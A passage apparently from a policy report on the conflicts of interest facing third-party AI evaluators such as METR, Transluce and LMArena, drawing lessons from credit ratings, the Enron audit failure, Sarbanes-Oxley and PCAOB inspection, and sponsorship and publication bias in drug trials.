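Researchers disagree about whether competition caused the decline. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the Fitch episode and compared Becker and Milbourn's view with the opposite view, that agencies don't sacrifice their reputation by inflating ratings. Results for government debt are mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

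Who pays the auditor may not be the main problem. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that regulators' reliance on credit ratings probably distorted them more than issuers' payments did. Many pension funds, for instance, are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade, so an issuer has reason to want the grade whether or not it is informative. Something similar could happen in AI if a law made a clean audit a condition of release. Developers would need the certificate, and a growing number of evaluators could compete to supply it. More evaluators would help with the shortage of expertise, but as long as developers choose among them, developers would also have more places to look for a favourable verdict.

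### How AI evaluators are funded

The best-known evaluators are small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and most such groups are non-profits, according to CNBC (2026). Much of their money comes from donors. METR's listed supporters include TED's funding initiative, the Audacious Project, foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also has support from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office.

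METR has not accepted money from AI companies, but it accepts a significant number of free tokens, the units companies use to measure and sell use of their models. METR uses these tokens for engineering and general research as well as for evaluations. CNBC reports that METR did not charge OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

METR's rules on donations have become stricter. An earlier fundraising post, METR's *FYI*, said METR would take money from individual employees of AI developers as long as they were not senior decision-makers and these gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The new rule doesn't rule out donors who only own shares in a developer.

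METR can be strict because it has raised a lot of money. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. Turning the money into evaluations is harder. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR competes for researchers with the developers, whose pay offers have been rising quickly.

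Transluce, another non-profit, agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December without payment. OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace. It must also approve each team member, and can screen them for conflicts of interest and for security and confidentiality problems.

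Anthropic directly pays one of its evaluators, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. It arranged for Faculty staff to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. According to CNBC, Anthropic said it was paying because the work was important and urgent, and acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Until then, this is an ordinary client-pays arrangement. Accenture is far larger than METR or Transluce, so losing Anthropic as a client would hurt it less than it would hurt a small specialist. But Accenture's other dealings with AI developers could also create a conflict of interest, as consulting fees did for Enron's auditor.

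Other evaluators have raised money from investors. Vals AI, which tests how well models do tasks from particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year, CNBC reports. LMArena (2026), which ranks models by users' preferences, raised $150 million in January at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It also sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Less than four months after it launched this service, clients were spending at a rate of more than $30 million a year. LMArena works with OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models it also ranks.

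LMArena says its methods are transparent and open-source, which makes a biased ranking easier to catch. But the companies it grades are also its customers, so it has the same problem as a rating agency. Its investors also put pressure on it, because they expect revenue to grow.

### Dependence without a fee

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that besides getting paid, evaluators need to worry about what happens after they publish an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" A non-profit that charges nothing can have much the same worry.

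Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is probably a bigger problem than free tokens. An evaluator with $71 million could buy a good deal of access to public models, but it can use unreleased models or read internal documents only if the developer agrees. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how its first Frontier Risk Report relied on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on non-public information about how the companies used them. If one of the four refused next time, METR could still publish, but it would know much less about that company. METR had earlier listed companies' willingness to grant access among the factors that would determine whether it became an auditor.

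When a non-profit reports a fault, a large part of what it puts at risk (V in the condition c × L > V) is this kind of access. For instance, a researcher who joined METR to study the most advanced models may care a lot about seeing the next one.

A developer can also use this leverage without removing an evaluator. It can leave a request unanswered or choose someone else for the next project. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two also intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may well be negotiating that assessment while it writes its report on the first one. UA.News reports that Anthropic gives evaluators different levels of access and that only METR has the highest. Evaluators at lower levels can therefore hope to gain more access.

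Evaluators also depend on a developer's employees for information. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If that fear spread, an evaluator could learn less even if it kept its laptops and passes.

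Non-profits may be able to withstand some of this pressure. METR sharply criticised part of Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, and Anthropic gave it employee-level access five months later. This is only one case, and outsiders cannot know whether METR held anything back. METR also works with several developers, and its donors support it largely because they expect it to be independent. If it covered up a serious problem and someone found out, it could lose those donors. L, the loss from being caught, is therefore large compared with that of an evaluator whose money comes from developers.

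Publicity can also discourage retaliation. Anthropic's chief executive has publicly promised to admit outsiders, so expelling METR after a bad report would be embarrassing, though quietly turning down a request would be much less so. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Every evaluator could easily adopt this safeguard, although it can't reveal requests that an evaluator decided not to make.

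### Other ways to choose and pay

The alternatives differ in whether developers must contribute and in who picks the evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund. Leading developers would each contribute, for example, 0.05% of what they invest in equipment and infrastructure for general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this contribution at about $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Five companies would together supply $50 million to $250 million, enough to matter to a field of small organisations.

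A pooled fund would stop any single developer from choosing its own evaluator or cutting off that evaluator's pay. The strongest objection is that a voluntary fund would still depend on developers collectively. They could reduce their contributions or leave if assessments became too expensive or embarrassing, and the fund's managers would know this. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to convene the first members and provide the initial money. That may be the quickest way to start, but it gives the industry a large role in designing the body that would select its assessors.

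A levy would deal with this by making payment compulsory. Drug regulation offers a precedent. Since a 1992 law, drug companies in the United States have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration, which now cover a large part of the cost of reviewing new medicines. A company can't avoid an unfavourable review by taking its fee to another agency. However, Congress must renew the programme every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates fees and review deadlines with the industry. The strongest objection to a levy is that the regulator may come to rely on the industry's money and feel obliged to review quickly in return. This would be a serious risk in AI, where developers want to release new models every few months. Fixing the rate by law for a long period and keeping deadlines out of the negotiations would reduce the risk.

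Governments could instead pay from general taxation, either by funding private evaluators or by doing the tests themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute already does both on a modest scale. Public money does the most to free evaluators from financial dependence on developers, but governments have interests of their own. CNBC reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and doesn't want to slow an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. An evaluator that relied on such a government might lose its budget for the same findings that would lead a developer to end an evaluator's contract. This is less likely when an evaluator has several sources of public money, as METR does with its British and European funding.

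Public assignment addresses choice as well as payment, because an authority would decide which evaluator examines which developer, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Licensing alone does not change who makes that choice. Fathom, the non-profit whose head warned CNBC that evaluators dependent on developers might "start rubber-stamping stuff", wants governments to license evaluators. But Gujarat's auditors invented readings even though the regulator could take away their licences.

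The strongest objection to assigning AI evaluators at random is that they are too few and not interchangeable. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified to take the same measurements. In AI, a biosecurity group can't replace a group that studies deceptive behaviour, and each evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this learning takes a lot of time. An authority, rather than the developer, could also choose from a short list of qualified evaluators for each kind of risk.

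Assigning evaluators to developers would work only if developers were required to give them access. In Gujarat, a plant that filed no audit report risked being closed and losing its water and electricity. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the study filed none in the first year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them.

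## Consulting work, rotation and inspection in accounting

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the United States still let companies pay their auditors but added safeguards. It limited what else an auditor could sell to a client, changed who appointed the auditor, restricted how long one partner could stay on an audit, and created a public inspector.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States, audited Enron. It kept a whole floor of auditors at Enron all year, according to the Journal of Accountancy. FindLaw's *The Enron Collapse and Auditor Independence* reports that Enron paid Andersen roughly $50 million in 2000, about half of it for consulting. The Los Angeles Times (2002) put the consulting part at $27 million.

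In February 2001, Andersen met to discuss Enron and decided to keep it as a client. Andersen estimated that the fees could reach $100 million a year and judged that it could manage the risks of Enron's business practices, according to Fox News (2015). In August, Enron employee Sherron Watkins told Andersen officials that she had serious concerns about Enron's off-the-books deals. Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million in October, restated its accounts to include billions of dollars in missing liabilities, and filed for bankruptcy in December.

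A criminal case about shredded documents put Andersen out of business. A jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, it gave up its licences, and other firms bought most of its practices. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but by then the firm could not recover (The Washington Times, *Arthur Andersen*). Morrison (2004), a retired accountant who began her career at Andersen, argued that staff had destroyed only things like duplicate memos and old magazines, and had done so before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, issued a subpoena. The Supreme Court found fault with the instructions to the jury but did not go as far as Morrison.

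The criminal case therefore never settled whether consulting fees had made Andersen lenient. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times in January 2002 that it was too early to know, but he described the general problem: "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client." In Accountancy Age's *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (2002), Andersen said that it had made one error of judgement about one partnership and that Enron had withheld information about another. If that is true, part of the failure was in finding the fault, the first factor in DeAngelo's formula.

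The Enron case is hard to reconcile with DeAngelo's argument that large firms are more independent. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion a year, so even $100 million from Enron would have been little more than 1% of it. If one year's fees are compared with one year's other revenue, the condition c × L > V implies that a purely self-interested Andersen should have reported any serious fault that outsiders had more than about a 1% chance of discovering. Either Andersen didn't recognise the faults as serious, or the people who made the decisions depended on Enron more than the firm did. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, could not spread his career over thousands of clients. The size of an auditor's organisation may therefore be a poor guide to how much the person signing the report depends on one client.

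### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Its main rules on auditors of listed companies are:

- **Other services.** An auditor may not sell an audit client bookkeeping, financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal audit, management or recruitment services, investment services or legal services. It may still sell tax advice and some other work if the client's audit committee approves in advance.
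- **Appointment.** The audit committee, a group of independent directors, hires, pays and supervises the auditor. Management no longer does.
- **Partner rotation.** The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must step aside after five years. The firm can stay indefinitely.
- **Cooling-off.** A firm may not audit a company if one of its top executives or financial officers worked on that company's audit, as an employee of the firm, within the previous year.
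- **Inspection.** A new non-profit body under the SEC, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors.

Rules on rotating audit partners and hiring former auditors would probably have changed little at Enron. Duncan had led the audit only since 1997. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had come from Andersen, but he moved in 1991, so a one-year limit would have expired long before Duncan took over the audit.

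Enron also had an audit committee, and Andersen presented it with lists of high-priority reporting risks in May 1999 and May 2000. Those lists are among the exhibits in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-511*, along with a summary of Andersen's fees from the second meeting. Giving such a committee the power to hire the auditor helps only if its members act on what the auditor tells them.

In 2025 the PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs. Chairs recommended a conservative approach to non-audit services, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. They also relied on informal discussions with management to judge the auditor's quality and independence. Management therefore keeps some influence over who audits its accounts, even though it no longer appoints the auditor.

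### Consulting fees and lenient audits

In early 2001, companies began publishing what they paid their auditors for non-audit work, which allowed researchers to test whether these fees were associated with weaker audits. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, compared the fees with two signs that managers may have adjusted their profits: large discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that depend on management's judgement, and profits that only just met or beat analysts' forecasts. Both signs were more common among companies that paid more for non-audit work and less common among those that paid more for the audit itself.

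DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence*, reached the opposite conclusion. They found no significant link between non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees and going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the next year. The result held under several other methods.

Both findings can be right. If an auditor gives no warning and the company fails within months, the omission is obvious and investors may sue. DeFond and colleagues thought that such market pressures outweighed the fees. Few people will notice that a lenient auditor let managers raise profits by a cent a share, so both c and L are smaller. But neither study shows that fees caused anything, because a fast-growing company may need more consultants and also have accounts that require more guesswork.

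Later results are just as mixed. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors with higher non-audit fees issued fewer going-concern opinions to distressed clients. The auditors may have been lenient, or, as the profession has long argued, consulting may have taught them enough about their clients to avoid false alarms. Biswas, Griffin and Lont, in *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, found that higher non-audit fees reduced the percentage of going-concern opinions around the time of the Act. Tests on private companies in Norway, using between 17,390 and 433,176 firm-years of data, showed no sign that high fees made auditors less willing to issue warnings.

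Studies of published opinions can also miss cases where an auditor, to protect a consulting contract, plans a less searching audit and never finds the fault. Even so, the evidence does not support the view that consulting fees usually corrupt auditors. The better argument for the ban is that it removes the temptation in the few cases where the fees are very large, and is only a small burden on companies because they can buy consulting from another firm.

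### Rotating partners and firms

Replacing the whole audit firm should reduce the influence that future fees give the client. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for ten more years, so those future fees, V, are worth $10 million if we ignore interest. If the auditor would lose $30 million of other business when a cover-up was discovered, it has a financial reason to report a fault only when the chance of discovery exceeds one in three. If the law requires it to leave after two more years, V is $2 million and the threshold falls to one in fifteen. The effect is weaker if the auditor hopes to sell the client consulting afterwards.

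Mandatory rotation loses the knowledge that the outgoing auditor has built up about a company. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s, and *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) covers the changes between 2006 and 2009. New auditors worked about 17% more hours in the first year and charged about 16% less than normal, but later raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount. The quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years.

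Pollution auditors in Gujarat had to stop auditing a plant after three years, but they still fabricated readings. Rotation doesn't help much if the client chooses the next auditor and lenient auditors win more business. The American compromise of rotating partners within a firm preserves more knowledge of the client, but the firm still wants to keep the client. Audit committee chairs told the PCAOB that they value continuity in the audit team, which suggests that even this limited rotation has drawbacks for clients.

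### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB inspects firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors review the firm as a whole, including its independence, its training and how it pays its partners, as Mondaq's *What Directors Should Be Asking About The Audit And The Auditors Now* explains. They also review the files of particular audits, which they choose mostly by risk. The firm sees a draft report and has 30 days to contest it. It can then ask the SEC to review the findings before the PCAOB publishes them.

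There is reasonable evidence that inspection makes auditors stricter. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, using the fact that some countries refused to admit American inspectors. Auditors who could be inspected issued going-concern opinions and reported serious weaknesses in companies' internal controls more often, and their clients showed fewer signs of managing their earnings. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that after inspectors criticised more of a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm issued more adverse opinions on controls. Those opinions went to clients whose accounts contained misstatements, so the increase wasn't just false alarms. The firm's fees also rose.

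The best-known figure in an inspection report is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The opinion may still have been correct. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) points out that a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts are materially wrong. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

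| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four in 2025, and 29 and 27 at the other two firms. Results were worse for audits of brokerage firms. Inspectors faulted 66% of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

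EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the Big Four's combined rate would have been 14% to 17% if earlier trends had continued. He also calculates that chance alone would produce the drop from 20% to 8% about once in 14,000 times. That probability assumes the inspected audits were chosen at random, but most were not.

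Kramer also notes that the four reports are dated over nine weeks, with EY's last, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. He suspects that the PCAOB's board or the SEC removed findings at the firms' request. The board's chairman and the SEC's chief accountant are both former EY partners, and neither body has said whether they recused themselves. Kramer admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. The firms may really have improved, but outsiders can't check, because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections secret. Inspectors, like auditors, can have conflicts of interest, and readers of their reports can't easily tell whether those conflicts affected the findings.

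### The PCAOB's position in 2026

The PCAOB is a private body that uses public powers, and opponents have challenged its constitutionality for years. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down its members' protection from removal (Federal News Network, *What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act ruling means to agencies*, 2010), so the SEC can now dismiss them at will. In 2024 the Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that people facing civil penalties from the SEC have the right to a jury trial. The PCAOB looks vulnerable to the same argument. Its staff investigate and prosecute cases, its own hearing officers decide them, and appeals go to the SEC (Covino and Reimer, *PCAOB Faces Constitutional Showdown After Jarkesy*, 2025).

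Accountants have made this argument in *Doe v. PCAOB*, where they also objected to how the PCAOB raises money and appoints its officers. The Justice Department was still defending the PCAOB in December 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Trump DOJ Defends Audit Board That Survived GOP Elimination Bid*, 2025). In June 2026 an appeals court ruled that one accountant could not sue under a pseudonym, but it did not decide the constitutional challenge itself (King & Spalding, *D.C. Circuit Affirms Denial of Pseudonymity in Constitutional Challenge*, 2026).

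Political control has changed the PCAOB faster than the courts have. The House of Representatives voted to abolish it in 2025, but the Senate removed the provision from the bill. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a mostly new board under Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at EY (SEC, 2026). The PCAOB's budget for the year is $362.1 million, down 9.4%, and $306 million of it comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers (SEC, 2026). In August the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026).

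Logothetis also wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' quality-control systems, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. Christina Ho, a former board member, supports that change and would prefer to move the PCAOB's powers to the SEC altogether. She thinks inspectors care too much about paperwork. She points out that deficiency rates rose over the past decade while restatements of company accounts fell, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026). But restatements may have fallen partly because auditors expected an inspector to read their files. Good written procedures also don't show whether an auditor had enough evidence for a particular opinion.

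### What carries over to AI

The ban on selling other services would be the easiest rule to copy. An evaluator could agree not to sell consulting to a developer whose safety claims it audits. The rule would have to cover the evaluator's whole corporate group, or a subsidiary could do the audit while its parent sold the consulting. It would also have to cover joint business, since a consulting firm can profit from helping other companies install the developer's models. American accounting rules already forbid most direct business relationships between an auditor and its client.

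Rotation is harder because evaluators are so few and specialised that a developer may have no suitable replacement. If a new AI auditor took three years to reach full quality, as the Italian results suggest for accountants, the developer would release many models in the meantime. Rotating the individuals on an evaluator's team is more practical. Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between industry and audit roles, whereas the American rule covers only moves from auditor to client. Applying them to moves from industry would keep some of the best-qualified people out of auditing for a time.

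Brundage and colleagues also recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could probably review every frontier AI audit, because there are so few developers, but it would have difficulty deciding what counts as a deficiency. PCAOB inspectors compare an audit file with detailed standards. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for AI evaluators' work, but there is no agreement on how much testing is enough to support a claim that a model won't sabotage its developer. The PCAOB's recent history is also a reason to protect such a body's budget and appointments by law from the start, although courts might strike down that protection. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, according to The National Law Review's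 *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026).

Financial auditors can check a company's records against outside sources, for example by asking a bank to confirm a balance or by tracing an invoice to the customer who paid it. AI evaluators have no comparable outside record of how dangerous a model is. Failed AI evaluations are also harder to count afterwards, because AI doesn't yet have an equivalent of the financial restatements that accounting researchers use as a rough record of failed audits.

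The people harmed also differ. Investors who relied on false accounts can sue the auditor and show what they lost. If someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the patients have probably never read the model's audit, and they would struggle to prove that a better audit would have protected them. Unless the law gives such people a claim, L for an AI auditor consists mainly of its reputation.

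These differences may call for a larger government role than accounting has. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, including aviation safety, cybersecurity at nuclear plants and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where risks to outsiders were severe and uncertain, claims were costly to verify and the information was sensitive. They recommend that governments take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models and leave audits of governance and security to private firms under public oversight. Governments of large jurisdictions might need hundreds of staff to do this. The comparison doesn't measure which regimes work best, so it supports the recommendation only indirectly.

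Accounting's experience is a good argument against refusing every audit that an AI developer pays for. Accounting has never given up client payment, and most of its audits don't end in scandal. Doxey and colleagues estimate that the market value lost around material restatements is tiny. An AI industry that waited for a perfectly independent payer might also go without audits for years. But accounting's experience is a weaker argument for relying on developer-paid audits, because its results come from a system in which auditors also face lawsuits, detailed standards and inspectors who read their files.

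## Study design and publication under a sponsor's control

Even if an AI evaluator met all the conditions that accounting sets for auditors, the developer could still influence the result by deciding what to test, how to test it and which findings to publish. Medicine has the best evidence on this, because drug companies sponsor (pay for) many trials of their own drugs and often design and run them too.

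The sponsor of a drug trial can get a favourable result without falsifying data. It can compare its drug with a weak rival, or with a strong rival at the wrong dose. It can measure the outcomes on which its drug does best, choose the analysis method after seeing the data, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. A list of such methods reported by Medical Xpress (2017) also includes "spin" in the conclusions and the way a sponsor frames the research question.

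### How much better sponsored trials look

Sponsorship bias is the tendency of studies to favour whoever paid for them. In 2017, Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues reviewed the evidence on this bias for Cochrane, an international organisation that summarises medical research. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

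Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The evidence on side effects came from only four papers and was too imprecise to show a difference.

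Standard checks of trial quality did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments at random, kept track of them and reported the planned outcomes about as well as other studies did. They were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. An AI auditor who checked only whether the developer had carried out its tests properly could miss the same kind of bias.

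Companies may also sponsor better drugs. A company that has studied a drug for years has a good idea of its prospects and won't pay for a large trial it expects to fail. Company trials are also often larger, which makes them more likely to detect a real benefit. The Cochrane figures can't rule out these explanations, because the sponsored and independent studies may not have tested the same products on similar patients. The pattern isn't universal. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery, of which five found a significant association and six did not.

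### Drugs that beat each other

Head-to-head trials, which compare two drugs directly, are a better test of whether sponsors simply have better drugs. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) collected 42 reports of such trials of newer schizophrenia drugs, 33 of them sponsored by drug companies. Two doctors read the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials, with drug names and doses masked, and rated which drug came out ahead. They rated the sponsor's drug ahead in 27.

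Trials comparing olanzapine with risperidone reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid for them. Olanzapine can't be both better and worse than risperidone overall, so the quality of the drugs can't explain this. One drug might relieve symptoms better while the other causes less weight gain, and each company might run the trial that suits its own drug. In that case, the choice of trial produces the favourable result.

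Heres and colleagues also looked for trial features that could have helped the sponsor. Research in the mid-1990s had suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without working any better. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in its trials. Competitors consistently used more, and some allowed up to 12 mg. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, although its most effective dose was 20 mg.

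Other design choices were less obvious. A drug whose dose doctors must raise slowly has less time to work in a short trial. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when some of its rivals arrived, so a trial could include patients it had already failed to help. Two trials counted a drug as equivalent to its competitor if it achieved just over 60% of the competitor's effect.

A sponsor can also avoid testing its product against serious competitors. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded clinical trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug.

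The blinded ratings are good evidence that the published conclusions favour sponsors, but the evidence on how this happens is weaker. The reviewers who searched for biased design knew who had sponsored each trial, and Heres and colleagues call this part of their work speculative. Most of the problems they found were subtle, and they did not think sponsors had set out to mislead. They suggest that a company ask its competitor to recommend the dose for the competitor's drug, which would take little effort and remove one of the clearest problems.

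### Trials as filed and as published

Publication bias arises when a study's result affects whether anyone publishes it. It is hard to measure because researchers usually can't see unpublished studies. Erick Turner and colleagues got around this by using files from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To get a drug approved, a company must give the FDA the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before it starts, so the company can't hide the trial or quietly change its main outcome later.

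*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compares the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with the matching journal articles. The trials tested 12 antidepressants on 12,564 patients.

| FDA's view of the trial | Journal article agreed | Journal article looked positive | No matching article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

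A doctor who read every journal article would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 trials (94%), while the FDA judged 38 of 74 trials positive (51%). The drugs' average effect looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

These figures compare two accounts of the same trials, so sponsors testing better drugs can't explain them. But they don't show who was responsible, because Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and researchers had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them. The study also had no comparison group of independently funded trials, so it can't show whether companies behave worse than other researchers.

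Some of the missing trials had been published in articles that combined several trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 23 of the 74 trials appeared only in such articles, and only nine were completely unpublished. The combined articles rarely gave the individual trial's result on the original question of whether the drug worked better than a placebo. Two trials of the antidepressant duloxetine featured in 44 and 36 articles respectively, so even repeated publication evidently does not ensure that a trial's result is reported.

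Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals reported all 15 positive trials accurately. Of the other 15, they reported seven accurately, and six remained unpublished. The last two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a combined article with a positive finding. That article did not use the planned method for handling patients who dropped out. Turner and colleagues calculated that the combined result would not have been significant under the planned method. The article's abstract gave the favourable finding, while the separate, non-significant results first appeared on the fifth page of the results section.

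Antidepressants are the best-studied case, but *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples of selective reporting in 40 medical conditions and about 50 treatments.

### Naming the outcome in advance

A trial usually measures many things, and some will look good by chance. If a drug does nothing and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Trial registration is meant to prevent researchers from presenting a chance result as the purpose of the study. They enter the trial in a public register and name its main outcome before they know the results.

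In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

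Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Loss of industry support was also an unlikely explanation, because companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials. Twelve of those 25 trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one, which is the best evidence that registration mattered. If researchers had been free to choose their main measure after seeing the results, almost half of the later trials could have reported a success.

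But registration began for the whole sample at about the same time, so the study can't separate its effect from that of other changes around 2000. Ordinary medical care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to improve on it. The institute had also become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin accept that they can't show causation.

The study also gives reason not to judge bias by funding alone. The trials were publicly funded, and whether they also had industry support made no difference to how often they reported a benefit. Researchers may want a positive result to advance their careers or because they believe in the treatment. An AI evaluator that takes no money from developers could likewise search its results for the most striking finding.

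### How well the remedies work

The United States opened a public register of clinical trials in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004, a committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish only trials registered in advance, and the registration rate rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required researchers to report basic results.

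Reporting has improved since then. Turner and colleagues later found that journals had accurately reported 11% of the negative trials of older antidepressants and 47% of those of newer ones. In the older trials, the drugs' average effect was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals. For the newer drugs, the figures were 0.24 and 0.29, and the gap disappeared when only doses clearly approved by the FDA were compared. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but lawsuits and bad publicity may have produced much of it even without them.

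Many researchers and companies still don't obey the rules. By 2022, the US government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law. Many journals that officially require advance registration also kept publishing trials that were registered late or not at all. The jump in 2005 suggests that losing access to good journals is a stronger threat than uncollected fines, although it works only when editors carry it out.

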